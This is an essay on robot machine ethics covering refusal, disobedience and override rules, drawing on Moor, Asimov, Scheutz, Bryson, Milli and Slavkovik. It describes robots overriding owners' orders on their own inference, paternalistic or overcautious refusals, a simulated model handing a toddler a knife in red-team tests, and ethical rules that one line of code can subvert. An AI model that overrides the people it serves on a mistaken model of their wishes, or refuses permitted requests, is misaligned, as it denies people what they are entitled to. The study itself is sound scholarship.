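# Refusal and deception in robots: the machine ethics of embodied artificial agents

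## What is an embodied artificial agent, and what does it mean to give one ethical limits?

An embodied artificial agent, or robot, is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out. People will sometimes ask a robot to do things that harm someone, and a robot that talks or gestures can give people false beliefs. Ethical limits are restrictions on what the robot does in those situations, such as a task it will not perform no matter who asks, or a false statement it will not make.

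Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes robots from other AI by their hardware. AI can consist entirely of software, whereas a robot senses the physical world and exerts force on it through actuators, such as a gripper or a turning wheel. On this account, a self-driving car is a robot, and very few robots look human. A factory arm that follows a fixed script with almost no sensing is also a robot, but it chooses nothing and so is not an agent in any useful sense. A robot vacuum cleaner does make simple choices, such as picking a new direction when it detects a wall.

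A social robot is designed to interact with people through speech, gesture or other social cues. One example is Paro, a robot seal that keeps patients company in care settings.

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) distinguishes it from computer ethics, which had mostly dealt with how people use machines. *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2017) describes a domestic robot playing a clapping game with a child. The child makes a mistake and pushes the robot, and a parent angrily pulls the child away. The robot detects the child's distress, shows a game on its chest screen and motions the child to sit in its warm lap. Whether a robot should step in between an upset child and a parent is a question for machine ethics. But the robot also plays its manufacturer's jingle when someone touches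 it and looks happy. Whether the company should have designed it to do that, and whether the parents should leave the child with the robot at all, are questions about the company and the parents.

Müller doubts that machine ethics is a coherent field. He argues that its weak versions use the word "ethics" for things that would not normally qualify, and that its strong versions describe moral agents that do not yet exist. This is an objection to describing robots as responsible beings. It applies less to the practical work of specifying how a robot should behave and checking whether it does, because that work does not require claiming that the robot is to blame when it goes wrong.

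### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorted machines by how much of the ethics goes on inside them.

An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockey in Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders, although nothing in the robot's workings concerns children.

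An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. Moor mentions cockpit devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and cash machines that limit daily withdrawals. A safe autopilot is a robotic example.

An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about many kinds of situations and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor imagined a robot that distributes aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina and must decide whom to help first.

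A full ethical agent also makes such judgements, and it has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example. The only robot examples are fictional, such as Andrew in Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man".

Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit agents because he thought implicit ones were too modest a goal and full ones were out of reach, perhaps permanently. He answered the objection that a machine without consciousness cannot really do ethics by saying that a chess program also lacks consciousness and still makes good moves.

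Refusal, in the strict sense of deliberately deciding not to carry out a request the machine has understood, requires something like an explicit agent. A cash machine that withholds money above the daily cap does not refuse in this sense, because it only compares two numbers and takes no account of what the money is for. Whether honesty requires an explicit agent is less clear. An implicit agent can be accurate, since a designer can wire a battery light to the real charge. But to avoid misleading someone in open conversation, a robot needs some representation of what that person will come to believe, which a fixed reflex does not provide. On Moor's reasoning, neither refusal nor honesty requires a full agent, though philosophers dispute whether anything less could lie.

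Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be one of degree, and that an explicit agent might only act as if it had general principles. Present-day language models, neural networks that learn from text to produce language, fall somewhere between the two. Their developers train a disposition into them, much as a bank builds in a withdrawal cap, but the model can apply the disposition to situations that nobody listed, and it can state a reason. The stated reason may not be what produced the behaviour.

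### Asimov's Three Laws and "Runaround"

The best-known limits on robots come from Asimov's fiction. His Three Laws of Robotics run, in brief:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov's three laws leave little room for refusal. A robot may disobey an order only to prevent harm to a human being, so it would have to obey a command to wreck a stranger's garden unless "harm" includes damage to property. The laws don't mention honesty. Moor counts Asimov's robots as explicit agents because they consult principles before acting, but he finds the principles inadequate. Under the clause about inaction, a household robot could leave home to prevent harm to strangers, or block its owner's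 plans because most plans carry some risk.

In Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", a robot gets stuck because two of the laws conflict. Powell and Donovan, two engineers on Mercury, urgently need selenium to repair a mining base, and Donovan sends a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch it. When Speedy does not return, they find it circling the deposit, which lies in a volcanic area full of caustic vapour. The laws in the story behave like weights. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have fetched the selenium, since obedience comes before self-preservation. But Donovan gave the order casually, and Speedy's makers had strengthened the Third Law, which covers self-preservation, because the model was expensive. The order draws the robot in and the danger drives it back, so it keeps circling. One of the engineers finally breaks the deadlock by going after the selenium himself, which triggers the First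 Law by putting a human life at risk.

Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, read this as a failure of communication. Donovan never told Speedy that lives depended on the errand, and Speedy didn't report the vapour because the conflict had reduced its speech to Gilbert and Sullivan lyrics. Briggs and colleagues rewrite the scene so that Speedy radios back that it cannot fetch the selenium without probable damage. Donovan explains that the crew may die without the selenium, and Speedy goes ahead. In another version, Speedy checks the geological charts and objects before setting out, and Donovan names some safer sectors.

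Their reading is persuasive for this story, where one missing fact determines what should take priority. Better communication would help less if both sides knew all the facts and still disagreed about what was worth risking.

Scheutz and Crowell (2007), in *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, built a mild version of the conflict into a real robot. A person and the robot had three minutes to find a spot from which the robot could transmit data. The robot's software represented obeying commands and finding the spot as separate goals. In one condition, obedience always came first. In the other, the search could take precedence once two minutes had passed without success. Five people worked with both versions, too few to tell us much about human attitudes. Their ratings showed no significant overall difference, though individuals differed in which version they preferred. The set-up does show that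 an engineer who gives a robot several goals has to decide how obedience ranks among them, even if the decision is to put it first every time.

### What a body changes

A reader can usually ignore a wrong sentence on a screen, but a robot that pours boiling water over someone injures them immediately. Mint's *All alone with a robot*, an opinion column from 2026, describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection during a demonstration in Beijing, fell on its back and thrashed until staff pinned it down to switch it off. Software without a body can also do things that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending money, so the difference is one of degree, although no backup can reverse a physical injury. Stopping does not always make a robot safe, either. If it halts halfway through lifting a patient out of bed, it puts the patient in a new kind of danger.

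A robot's body can also endanger people who never asked it for anything. In Arnold and Scheutz's living room example, the robot has to steer around family members on the floor, who may not be the ones giving it orders. A chatbot can harm third parties too, but generally only if a person or other software acts on its words.

Arnold and Scheutz note that people automatically infer from a robot's appearance whether it is likeable or smart, and treat its movements as signs of a goal or of something it is looking for. A robot that turns its head towards a speaker seems to be paying attention, even if its software is not processing the speech. Designers therefore have to think about honesty in posture and motion as well as in speech. Arnold and Scheutz also cite preliminary work by Li in which people found robots more persuasive and engaging in the room than on a screen, while an on-screen robot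 and an on-screen virtual character fared about the same. This suggests that physical presence has an effect of its own. If that holds up, a robot's refusal or falsehood may influence people more than the same words from a screen.

Several problems do not depend on a body. A chatbot also receives harmful requests, has to phrase its refusals, and can make false statements. Social reactions do not require a body either. Scheutz and Crowell report that people saw a computer as more human when it had a conversational, emotional and humorous style. A virtual character also has a face and gestures, so most concerns about misleading appearances apply to it as well. Of the three, only the robot is physically present and able to touch or injure people within reach.

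### From a spoken request to a movement

Many recent robots use a language model to interpret people's requests. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system that uses two models. The orchestrator handles the conversation, analyzes the scene and plans. The vision-language-action model converts camera images and an instruction in words into motor commands.

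Suppose a user tells the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With the user's permission, the orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and chooses suitable clothes. It writes a plan in ordinary language, with steps such as putting the rain jacket in the luggage, and passes each step to the action model. The action model splits the step into actions that take a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket out of the wardrobe. It may split these again into primitive motions, such as moving the gripper left or closing it. Meanwhile, the orchestrator checks whether each step has succeeded and decides when to start the next one.

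Google DeepMind (2026) kept this division in its next generation of models, whose action model can control full humanoids. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* calls the planning model a "high-level brain" that hands movement over to a lower-level model.

The process often breaks down, so a robot that does not do as asked may have failed rather than refused. In DeepMind's own tests on long tasks, the failure rate was 22% even with the better of two orchestrators: 9% from bad plans, 9% from failed movements and 4% from misjudging whether a step was complete. The same ambiguity arose in the RoboHarm tests of MolmoAct2, a robot-control model from the institute Ai2. According to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*, the model completed only six of 100 trials of dangerous tasks, but it cannot refuse in language, so nobody can read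 its failures as safety decisions.

### Where a limit could sit

A designer can put a limit at several points along this path. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where a humanoid is asked to run a bath, "nice and toasty". The words are harmless, but water that is too hot can harm a frail resident.

Developers can set limits in training by shaping the planning model so that it tends to recognise scalding as a risk and object. Gemini Robotics 1.5 inherits training against hate speech, sexually explicit content and the disclosure of personal information, and DeepMind reports strong compliance in its own adversarial tests. However, good conduct in text may not carry over to a body. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on the same everyday situations twice,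 as written hypotheticals and as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in a home. The results do suggest that how well a limit learned from text works in a robot depends on how well the robot understands the scene.

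Limits can also be set in written instructions, where the operator gives the model a standing rule such as a maximum water temperature. In one of DeepMind's tests, the rule is that the robot must use two arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms and may not lift anything heavier. Such rules are easy to read and change, and therefore easy to remove. The model also still has to judge an object's weight from a camera image.

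A designer can also add a second program that checks the plan before the robot carries it out. A robot described in Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* has a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates what would follow from an action. DeepMind has used a second model to judge the first one's answers, and reports that this judge can correct them. Such a check can catch the planner's mistakes, provided it does not misread the scene in the same way.

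The motor controls come last. There, collision avoidance and similar systems act on the movement itself, whatever the request was and however cleverly someone phrased it. These systems are implicit agents in Moor's sense, with the same limitation as the cash machine. A collision system can stop an arm from striking a child, but it cannot detect that the arm is gently handing the child a knife.

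## Should a robot ever refuse what a person asks of it?

### Refusals, breakdowns and safety stops

A robot that stands still after an order may have refused it, but it may also have a dead motor, or a sensor may have cut the power because someone stepped too close. In *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) warn against calling all these cases disobedience. They reserve the word for an action that presupposes some understanding of the instruction it violates. On this view, a lift that sticks between floors has not disobeyed the person who pressed the button, and it could not have obeyed her either, because it only responds to a closing circuit.

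Refusing a request is different from breaking down or stopping when a collision system halts an arm, and a person has to respond differently to each. She repairs a broken robot and clears the path of one that has stopped for an obstacle. A robot that refuses has a reason, so she can supply a fact it lacked or argue that the reason is a bad one.

The usual model for a good refusal is the guide dog, whose trainers teach it to disobey clearly unsafe commands from its handler. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) starts from this example and ranks artificial agents by autonomy, from those that only obey to those that generate and revise their own goals. A guide dog would sit well below the top of such a scale, because it does not choose where its handler goes and disobeys only to keep her safe.

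### Five kinds of request

A robot might turn down a request for several reasons, one of which is that the request is impossible. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a homeowner who asks for a sandwich when there is no food in the house. A robot that declines is hardly making a decision, because it is reporting that there is no food.

Other requests are possible to carry out but unsafe. In The Conversation's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say “No”*, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz imagines a kitchen robot standing behind a chef when someone tells it to lift a knife and walk forward. A request can also be illegal without putting anyone at risk, as when a passenger tells a robot taxi to make a forbidden U-turn on an empty street.

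Scheutz also mentions a student who orders her robot tutor to do all her homework. This is usually legal and injures nobody, but if she hands the work in as her own she is cheating, so the request is unethical. Suppose a man sends his delivery robot to push to the front of the queue at a bakery. His request is antisocial, though few people would call it a grave wrong, because it breaks a shared rule of conduct and treats the people waiting as if they did not count.

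The kinds overlap. A request to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, is illegal, unethical and, in the broad sense, antisocial.

### Scheutz's case for refusal

In *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (Scientific American, 2017), Scheutz and Gordon Briggs start from the premise that people who give orders make mistakes, stop paying attention and sometimes mean harm. In one of their examples, a busy owner tells a household robot to pour the olive oil, thinking the robot is already at the dining table, and it pours the oil onto a hot stove. A man reading his notes on the way to a meeting orders his car to go faster, unaware that it has slowed down because of black ice. A prankster finds a care robot next to an elderly woman who has dozed off on a park bench, and sends it away to buy him a pizza.

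The next premise is that an unconditionally obedient robot will carry out instructions despite these faults. If a prankster in the park sent it to the pizza parlour, it would go and leave its patient unattended, whereas a human carer would ask why a stranger was giving her orders.

The argument also requires that the robot can sometimes detect what the person has missed. In these stories it can, because the robot is in the kitchen with the stove and the car's traction control has already registered the ice. Finally, there must be no harmless way to do what the person wants. In Scheutz's example, a car is told to reverse while a dog is asleep in the driveway. The car should steer around the dog if it can and refuse only if it cannot.

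When all of this holds, it is hard to see why the robot should obey. The premise about noticing is the weakest. The language models that Bhamidipaty and colleagues used to control a simulated robot often misunderstood their surroundings, and a robot that misreads a scene can refuse a harmless request as easily as it can carry out a harmful one. Wrong refusals also hurt people, such as a patient who needs the water she asked for. Scheutz's argument therefore supports giving robots the power to refuse, but it does not settle how readily they should use it.

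The rule used in Scheutz's own laboratory permits a robot not to perform an action if the action could possibly cause harm, but almost any action could. Scheutz himself observes that a ball thrown out of a window may land harmlessly in the yard or make a driver swerve. Moor found the same problem in Asimov's clause about inaction. Scheutz also holds that robots should in general never do anything illegal, or anything legal but undesirable. That would forbid an illegal U-turn on the way to a hospital, and it does not specify who decides what is undesirable.

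### Robots as tools

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, bases her argument on ownership. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she insists that such servants must not be persons. People design, build, buy and run robots. Every goal a robot has comes from them, even a learned one, because somebody decided how the robot would learn. When a tool does damage, the fault ordinarily lies with the operator, or with the manufacturer if the tool was badly made, and Bryson wants the same rule for robots.

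Bryson worries that if people describe machines as ethical decision-makers, the institutions behind them can blame the machines. She already sees a version of this at unstaffed railway stations, which work well until a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or find the passenger a taxi to the airport. A hospital whose robot turned a patient away could similarly blame the robot's judgement. In Bryson's view, the honest description would be that the people who built and ran the robot had decided in advance what it would not do.

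This is a good objection to one way of talking about refusal, but a weaker objection to refusal itself. Bryson wants machines to operate "within the limits we set for them". She even suggests that a robot might sensibly avoid someone who is damaging it until its owner has been told, provided that person is not the owner. Briggs and Scheutz call robots mechanical tools for which humans must take responsibility. Both sides could accept a robot that refuses to pour oil onto a stove.

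The hard case is an owner who knows exactly what he is asking for and wants it anyway. In Bryson's second metaphor, a robot with no goals except its owner's is an extension of the owner, so it should not resist him. But the "we" who set the limits can include manufacturers and legislators, and her essay does not settle whose limits take priority when they conflict with the owner's wishes.

### The critique of artificial moral agents

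van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, attack a narrower target, namely robots that reason about morality without a person's input at the time. They argue that the reasons people give for building them do not hold up. If the aim is to prevent harm, engineers already know how to do that. They put guards on lawn mowers and sensors in lift doors, and nobody uses a chainsaw in a daycare centre. A therapy dog works among frail people after training in safe behaviour, and no one demands that it reason ethically. Robots built on these lines would be safe robots, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that is what people should call them.

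They also question Scheutz's claim, made elsewhere, that any everyday decision can become morally charged if what a robot does or fails to do might harm someone. Once harm includes the misuse of personal data, every television, fridge and kettle with an internet connection would need moral reasoning, which they find untenable. A robot that polices its user to prevent misuse restricts the user's autonomy, and it is often unclear what counts as misuse. They imagine a woman drinking at home with her partner. He becomes violent and she runs to her car, but its breathalyser stops it from starting. They ask how anyone should have programmed the car. Their paper ends by calling for a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills.

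*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects differing replies from several machine ethicists and commentators. Fabio Fossa argues that a robot can be safe without being moral. He imagines a patient in the future whose illness has left her judgement intact and who decides to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her. It never hurts her physically, so it is perfectly safe, but many people would say it is wronging her.

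Alejandro Rosas concedes more, arguing that a machine with a narrow job can do the right thing by following fixed rules and will need moral reasoning only as the range of facts and situations it deals with grows. That distinction seems right, and it limits how far the lawn mower comparison applies. A mower does one thing, so its maker knows where to put the guard, but a household robot that accepts any spoken request can do harm in too many ways for its maker to guard against each one.

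The breathalyser story also weakens the case of those who tell it, because the device in the car is the sort of simple safety feature they recommend. Like the cash machine with its withdrawal cap, it ignores the reason for the request, so the woman is trapped in the driveway. Adam Poulsen replies that a breathalyser should not be a moral reasoner at all, since a dilemma could arise in which either choice does harm. He may be right, but the woman would still need some way to overrule the machine.

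Alan Winfield, a roboticist who builds experimental ethical robots but is sceptical of putting them to use, gives a different reason for caution. He and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. He thinks such robots are unusually vulnerable to hacking because their good conduct depends on a few lines. Designers who give a robot ethical rules therefore have to protect them. Leaving the rules out would not remove the danger, because a robot that obeys everyone can be misused without being hacked.

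### When disobedience serves the owner

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) use a mathematical model to determine whether a robot could serve its owner better by sometimes ignoring her orders. The arguments above mostly don't address this question.

A person supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round she orders an action, and the robot performs that action or a different one. The value of an action *a* to her, *Q*(*a*), is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and smoothness. She knows the weights, but the robot can learn about them only from her orders. She also makes mistakes, and her chance of ordering *a* is proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/β), where β measures how error-prone she is. When β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best action, and as β grows, her orders become more random.

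Milli and colleagues define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. Its "autonomy advantage" is how much more value it achieves, on average, than it would by following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so only a robot that sometimes disobeys can do better. The best possible robot weighs all the preferences the person might have in light of her past orders. It obeys every order only if the person never errs, and they prove that on average it never does worse than an obedient robot.

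Suppose a woman asks her robot for coffee every morning. Decaf is worth 10 to her and regular is worth 0, but she is half asleep and names the wrong one on one morning in five, which makes β about 7.2 in the formula. An obedient robot gets her coffee right on four mornings in five, for an average value of 8.

A robot that infers preferences starts with no idea what she likes. After her first order, the odds are 4 to 1 that she prefers what she named, so it obeys. If she says "decaf" three mornings in a row and then "regular", each "decaf" multiplies the odds in favour of decaf by 4 and the "regular" divides them by 4. The odds are then 16 to 1, so the robot makes decaf despite her order. In the long run it makes decaf every day, which means it follows her spoken order only 80% of the time. It averages 10, and its autonomy advantage is 2.

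Suppose she works a night shift after 30 of those 100 mornings. On those days she wants regular, which is worth 10 to her, while decaf is worth 0. She still misspeaks one time in five. The robot's model doesn't account for her shifts, so when it hears "decaf" 62 times and "regular" 38 times, it treats her as a decaf drinker who often misspeaks. It serves decaf every day, is right on 70 mornings and averages 7. The obedient robot still averages 8. The overconfident robot's advantage of 2 is now a loss of 1, which Milli and colleagues call "rebellion regret". If she had worked fewer than 20 night shifts, the overconfident robot would still have scored higher, because it would have been wrong less often than she was.

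Simulations by Milli and colleagues, with ten possible actions and ten features, show the same reversal. Robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features were more obedient, and still ended up doing better than blindly obedient ones. The researchers conclude that designers should give robots richer models, and that for now robots should err towards obedience.

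They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is too poor. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which was ten orders in their test. During that period, it checks whether each order, taken alone, would be the best choice under some set of preferences in its model. If it often finds no such set, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The check would not have helped the coffee drinker, though, because each of her orders made sense alone. A fixed taste for decaf explains an order for decaf, and a fixed taste for regular explains an order for regular. It would be simpler for the robot to say that she usually has decaf and ask whether she meant this order, but their model gives the robot no way to ask.

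The result bears on refusal more narrowly than the paper's title suggests. Milli and colleagues assume that the person and the robot share a single goal, the person's own good as she sees it, and their model leaves out everyone else's interests. The robot may disobey her orders, but it never works against her goal. If she wanted to defraud her neighbours with phishing emails, a robot that inferred her wishes perfectly would send them. The theorems support disobeying orders given by mistake, but a designer who wants the robot to protect other people needs a separate argument.

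### Ten refusals and who may override them

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine that always does what people ask is sometimes dangerous. In their view, machines are also sometimes wrong, so a responsible refusal has to come with reasons and, in at least some situations, a way for the person to make the final decision. They work from ten examples, sorted by the kind of justification the robot has.

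| The request | Why the robot declines | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A blind owner tells a robot guide dog to go at a green light | A driver is running the red light | Objective |
| A patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water | Another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest, and that patient's own robot is not close by | Objective |
| A homeowner asks for a sandwich | The robot's battery is empty | Objective |
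| A homeowner asks for a sandwich | There is no food in the house | Objective |
| A passenger hurrying to hospital orders an illegal U-turn | It is illegal (the passenger then forces the robot to do it) | Normative |
| A passenger tells a robot taxi to go off-road | The trip is safe for the passenger but will damage the vehicle | Normative |
| A passenger orders an illegal U-turn on an empty street without cameras | It is illegal even if nobody sees | Normative |
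| A user tells an assistant to write and send phishing emails | It is immoral | Normative |
| A homeowner asks for a beer | He is an alcoholic | Normative |
| Someone asks a cleaning robot to mop up a spill | Another robot is due to clean that floor later | Practical |

An objective justification rests on evidence that the robot cannot or should not comply, a normative one on a law or a moral rule, and a practical one on efficiency. None of the ten requests is merely antisocial, although Slavkovik and colleagues give antisocial requests a row of their own when they set out which refusals a user may override:

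| Reason for refusing | May the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the environment, which includes people nearby | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical | Yes |
| It is antisocial | Yes |
| It is illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user override a refusal only if she shows that she has the authority to do so and accepts liability for the result. If the robot refused on ethical, social or legal grounds, they also want a structured dialogue before the override, in which the robot explains the norm and the reasons behind it.

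They argue for barring override when people nearby are in danger because those people haven't consented to the risk. A factory worker near an industrial robot cannot accept or veto a risk the way its operator can. The argument is sound, and Poulsen's design for an autonomous wheelchair applies it well. The wheelchair lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed, but locks him out of the controls when he is about to hit someone.

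But people who receive phishing emails have not consented either, and the table allows a user who accepts liability and sits through the dialogue to order the assistant to send such emails. Nor has a person whom the robot insults on its owner's instructions consented, nor have the customers in the bakery queue. If lack of consent rules out override in the factory, it ought to count in these cases as well.

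Slavkovik and colleagues justify the ethical and legal rows by saying that machines are first and foremost tools that extend a person's will. This justification is too broad, because an industrial robot is just as much a tool, and they do not let its operator endanger other workers. Another possible justification is that money can compensate for a financial loss but not for a crushed hand, so accepting liability is enough only when the loss is financial. This holds only sometimes, because fraudsters do not usually wait to be sued, and a victim who has lost her savings may never get them back.

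A better defence is that robots detect a body in the path of an arm more reliably than they judge right and wrong, and that people disagree about ethics in good faith. A robot that could not be overruled would impose its maker's view of every disputed question on everyone who used it. This is a strong reason to allow override in disputed cases, such as the homework request, but it doesn't justify override for phishing, which hardly anyone defends.

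It is also hard to decide when a robot should refuse a request that endangers the user. Slavkovik and colleagues say the guide dog's owner should have no power to send it into the road, yet their table lets users override refusals that protect only the user. These positions are consistent if users must know about the danger before they can override a refusal, since the blind owner does not know about the car. In another of their examples, a medical robot refuses a risky approach that a surgeon considers necessary. They present the surgeon as a user accepting a risk to himself, but the patient bears the risk, so the consent that matters is the patient's.

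The rule against endangering others can also be too strict. The woman with the breathalyser would endanger other drivers who haven't agreed to the risk, so under the table's rules she would have to stay in the driveway with a violent man. The table allows emergency override for the sake of the machine but not in this case. The order of the examples is also odd. Slavkovik and colleagues say the last six can be seen as running from the least to the most acceptable cases for a person to reject the robot's refusal. Taken literally, this means it is more acceptable to overrule the robot about phishing than about the U-turn on the way to hospital.

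These cases suggest sorting refusals by who would bear the harm, whether they have agreed to it and how bad it would be. Consent alone is not a sufficient test, because nobody in the bakery queue has agreed to let the robot in, and a robot that could never be overruled without such consent would refuse to commit even small rudenesses. A more defensible rule would prevent users from overruling a refusal when the request would seriously harm people, physically or financially, without their agreement, unless obeying would prevent something worse. Users could still overrule the robot about minor or disputed wrongs. However, the robot would have to estimate how serious a harm is, which is harder than detecting a person nearby. Slavkovik and colleagues' simpler categories are easier to implement, which may make them the better choice for a robot with poor judgement.

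### The alcoholic and the beer

The robot's refusal to fetch the beer is paternalism, because it interferes with the choice of the man who asked for his own good. Slavkovik and colleagues allow him to override the refusal, whether the reason for it is classed as ethical or as a danger to the user, so in effect the robot may object but must then fetch the beer.

van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise a similar case, an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, to show how hard it is to say what a good robot would do. Erica Neely, writing in Poulsen and colleagues' paper, replies that it depends what the robot is for. If it is simply a second pair of hands, it should bring the wine. She compares it to the extendable grabber people use for high shelves, which does not assess whether it is reaching for a sock or a syringe of heroin. If the person has taken on a care robot to look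 after his health, he has implicitly agreed to some interference, and the robot should probably refuse. She then qualifies this. Patients have a right to refuse or withdraw from treatment, and in palliative care the harm done by a fourth glass may not matter.

In the same paper, Susan and Michael Anderson would involve the patient's doctor. If she has told the robot to contact her when he starts drinking heavily, which could be a sign of depression or interfere with his medication, the robot should call her and withhold the wine. The doctor's instruction is a better basis for the decision than the robot's own judgment. But a machine in the man's home would then be reporting on his drinking, and he may mind that more than going without a glass of wine.

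Prior consent seems to be the best ground for a robot's refusing to bring an alcoholic a drink. A man who is trying to stop drinking might tell his robot, while sober, not to bring him beer whatever he says later. The instruction would be useless if he could always override it, but if he never could, the robot could hold him to a decision he has sincerely changed his mind about. One compromise is to let him cancel the instruction at any time but have the cancellation take effect only the next day.

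Without such an instruction, the robot would have to guess. It could reason as Milli and colleagues' robot does and treat one request for beer after six sober months as a slip. But the beer might be for a guest, and a robot whose model didn't account for guests would repeat the mistake about the night shifts.

The effect of a refusal also depends on whether the man can get the beer himself. If he can walk to the fridge, the robot has done little more than express disapproval. But if he cannot get out of bed, he gets no beer, and the robot controls a part of his life that other adults control for themselves. Care robots are largely meant for people who are this dependent, so by default they should bring the drink, perhaps after a warning, unless the person has agreed beforehand that they should not.

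## How can a robot tell which requests to refuse?

A harmless request can lead a robot to do something wrong. Briggs and colleagues give the example of a contractor laying a floor who asks his robot for one more plank. The robot walks out of the house and rips a board off the neighbour's fence. Nobody wanted to damage the fence, so a robot that checked only for malicious requests would have found nothing to refuse.

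### One plank and five tests

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed five conditions that a request should meet before a robot accepts it. In *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, Ackerman traces them to the "felicity conditions" of linguistics, which concern whether a listener understands a request in context and can carry it out. The robot checks the five conditions in a fixed order.

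The first question is whether the robot knows how to fetch a plank. It has to work out that "plank" means a floorboard like the ones already laid, and it needs a routine for finding, gripping and carrying one.

In the capacity test, the robot checks whether it is physically able to do the task now, and whether it normally is. The contractor needs to know both, because a robot with a jammed gripper can carry planks again once it is repaired, while a robot without arms is the wrong robot for the job. The robot must also know where to find a plank within reach. If the stack in the hall is empty, a robot that is simply looking for planks will accept the ones in the fence.

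The robot must next consider priority and timing. It may be holding up a beam when the contractor calls. To answer correctly, it needs to know what its current task is for, what happens if it lets go, and how long the errand will take.

Under social role, the robot must judge whether its position obliges it to carry out the request for this person. It has to recognise who is speaking, whether that person directs its work, and whether fetching materials is part of that work. Briggs and colleagues give two examples of robots that get this wrong. One follows a stranger who stops it in the street. The other works in a care home and follows a resident to her room when it should have stayed available in the common area. They include the plank here too, because the contractor's authority over the robot does not permit the robot to take whatever it can reach.

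The last test is normative permissibility, or whether the action would break a norm. The robot needs to know that the fence belongs to the neighbour and that taking part of it requires her consent. It has to test its plan as well as the request, because a request to get a plank breaks no norm, but the robot might work out a plan that does, such as pulling a board off the fence. Usually the right response is another plan, such as fetching a board from the van. If the van has none left, the robot can report that the only planks it can see are in the neighbour's fence.

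Briggs and colleagues add that if the contractor had told the robot to take a plank from the fence next door, it could have treated his words as implying consent. But a contractor cannot consent on a neighbour's behalf, so his instruction is at most evidence that she has agreed, and the robot would do better to ask.

The permissibility test also depends heavily on what the robot knows. As Ackerman explains, an action counts as acceptable if the robot does not know that it is dangerous. Under that rule, a robot with no information about who owns the fence would take the board. If it instead refused whatever it did not know to be allowed, it could touch almost nothing in the house, since few objects are labelled with their owner's name.

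The five tests are useful because each failure gives a different reason for refusing, which the person can try to address. In one of Briggs and Scheutz's demonstrations, a robot standing on a table refuses to walk forward because it would fall off the edge. The person promises to catch it, and it walks. But the fixed order of the tests has a drawback. If someone tells a robot with a broken gripper to hit a bystander and the robot reports only the broken gripper, he may conclude that it would otherwise have obeyed. The robot should check permissibility even when an earlier test has failed.

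### The ethical governor

The five tests list what a robot should check, but not how software could check it. One of the earliest working answers came from military robotics. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the software that proposes actions and the motors or weapons that carry them out. It is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits.

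In each cycle, the governor's evidence module turns sensor readings, mission facts and the proposed action into short logical statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". A second module then retrieves the rules in force and checks the prohibitions. One prohibition, drawn from the laws of war, applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the shot.

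If no prohibition applies, the governor checks whether at least one rule of engagement obliges the robot to use force. Otherwise, the robot holds its fire. Once the governor finds such a rule, another module searches through weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions for a combination likely to stop the target with the least damage to anything else. Whenever the governor blocks an action, it tells the operator which rule was at stake and alerts the planning software, which can look for an alternative.

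A governor for the contractor's robot might prohibit an action if "the object is fixed in place AND it belongs to someone outside the job". If the robot proposed pulling a board off the fence, the evidence module would supply both facts and the governor would block the movement.

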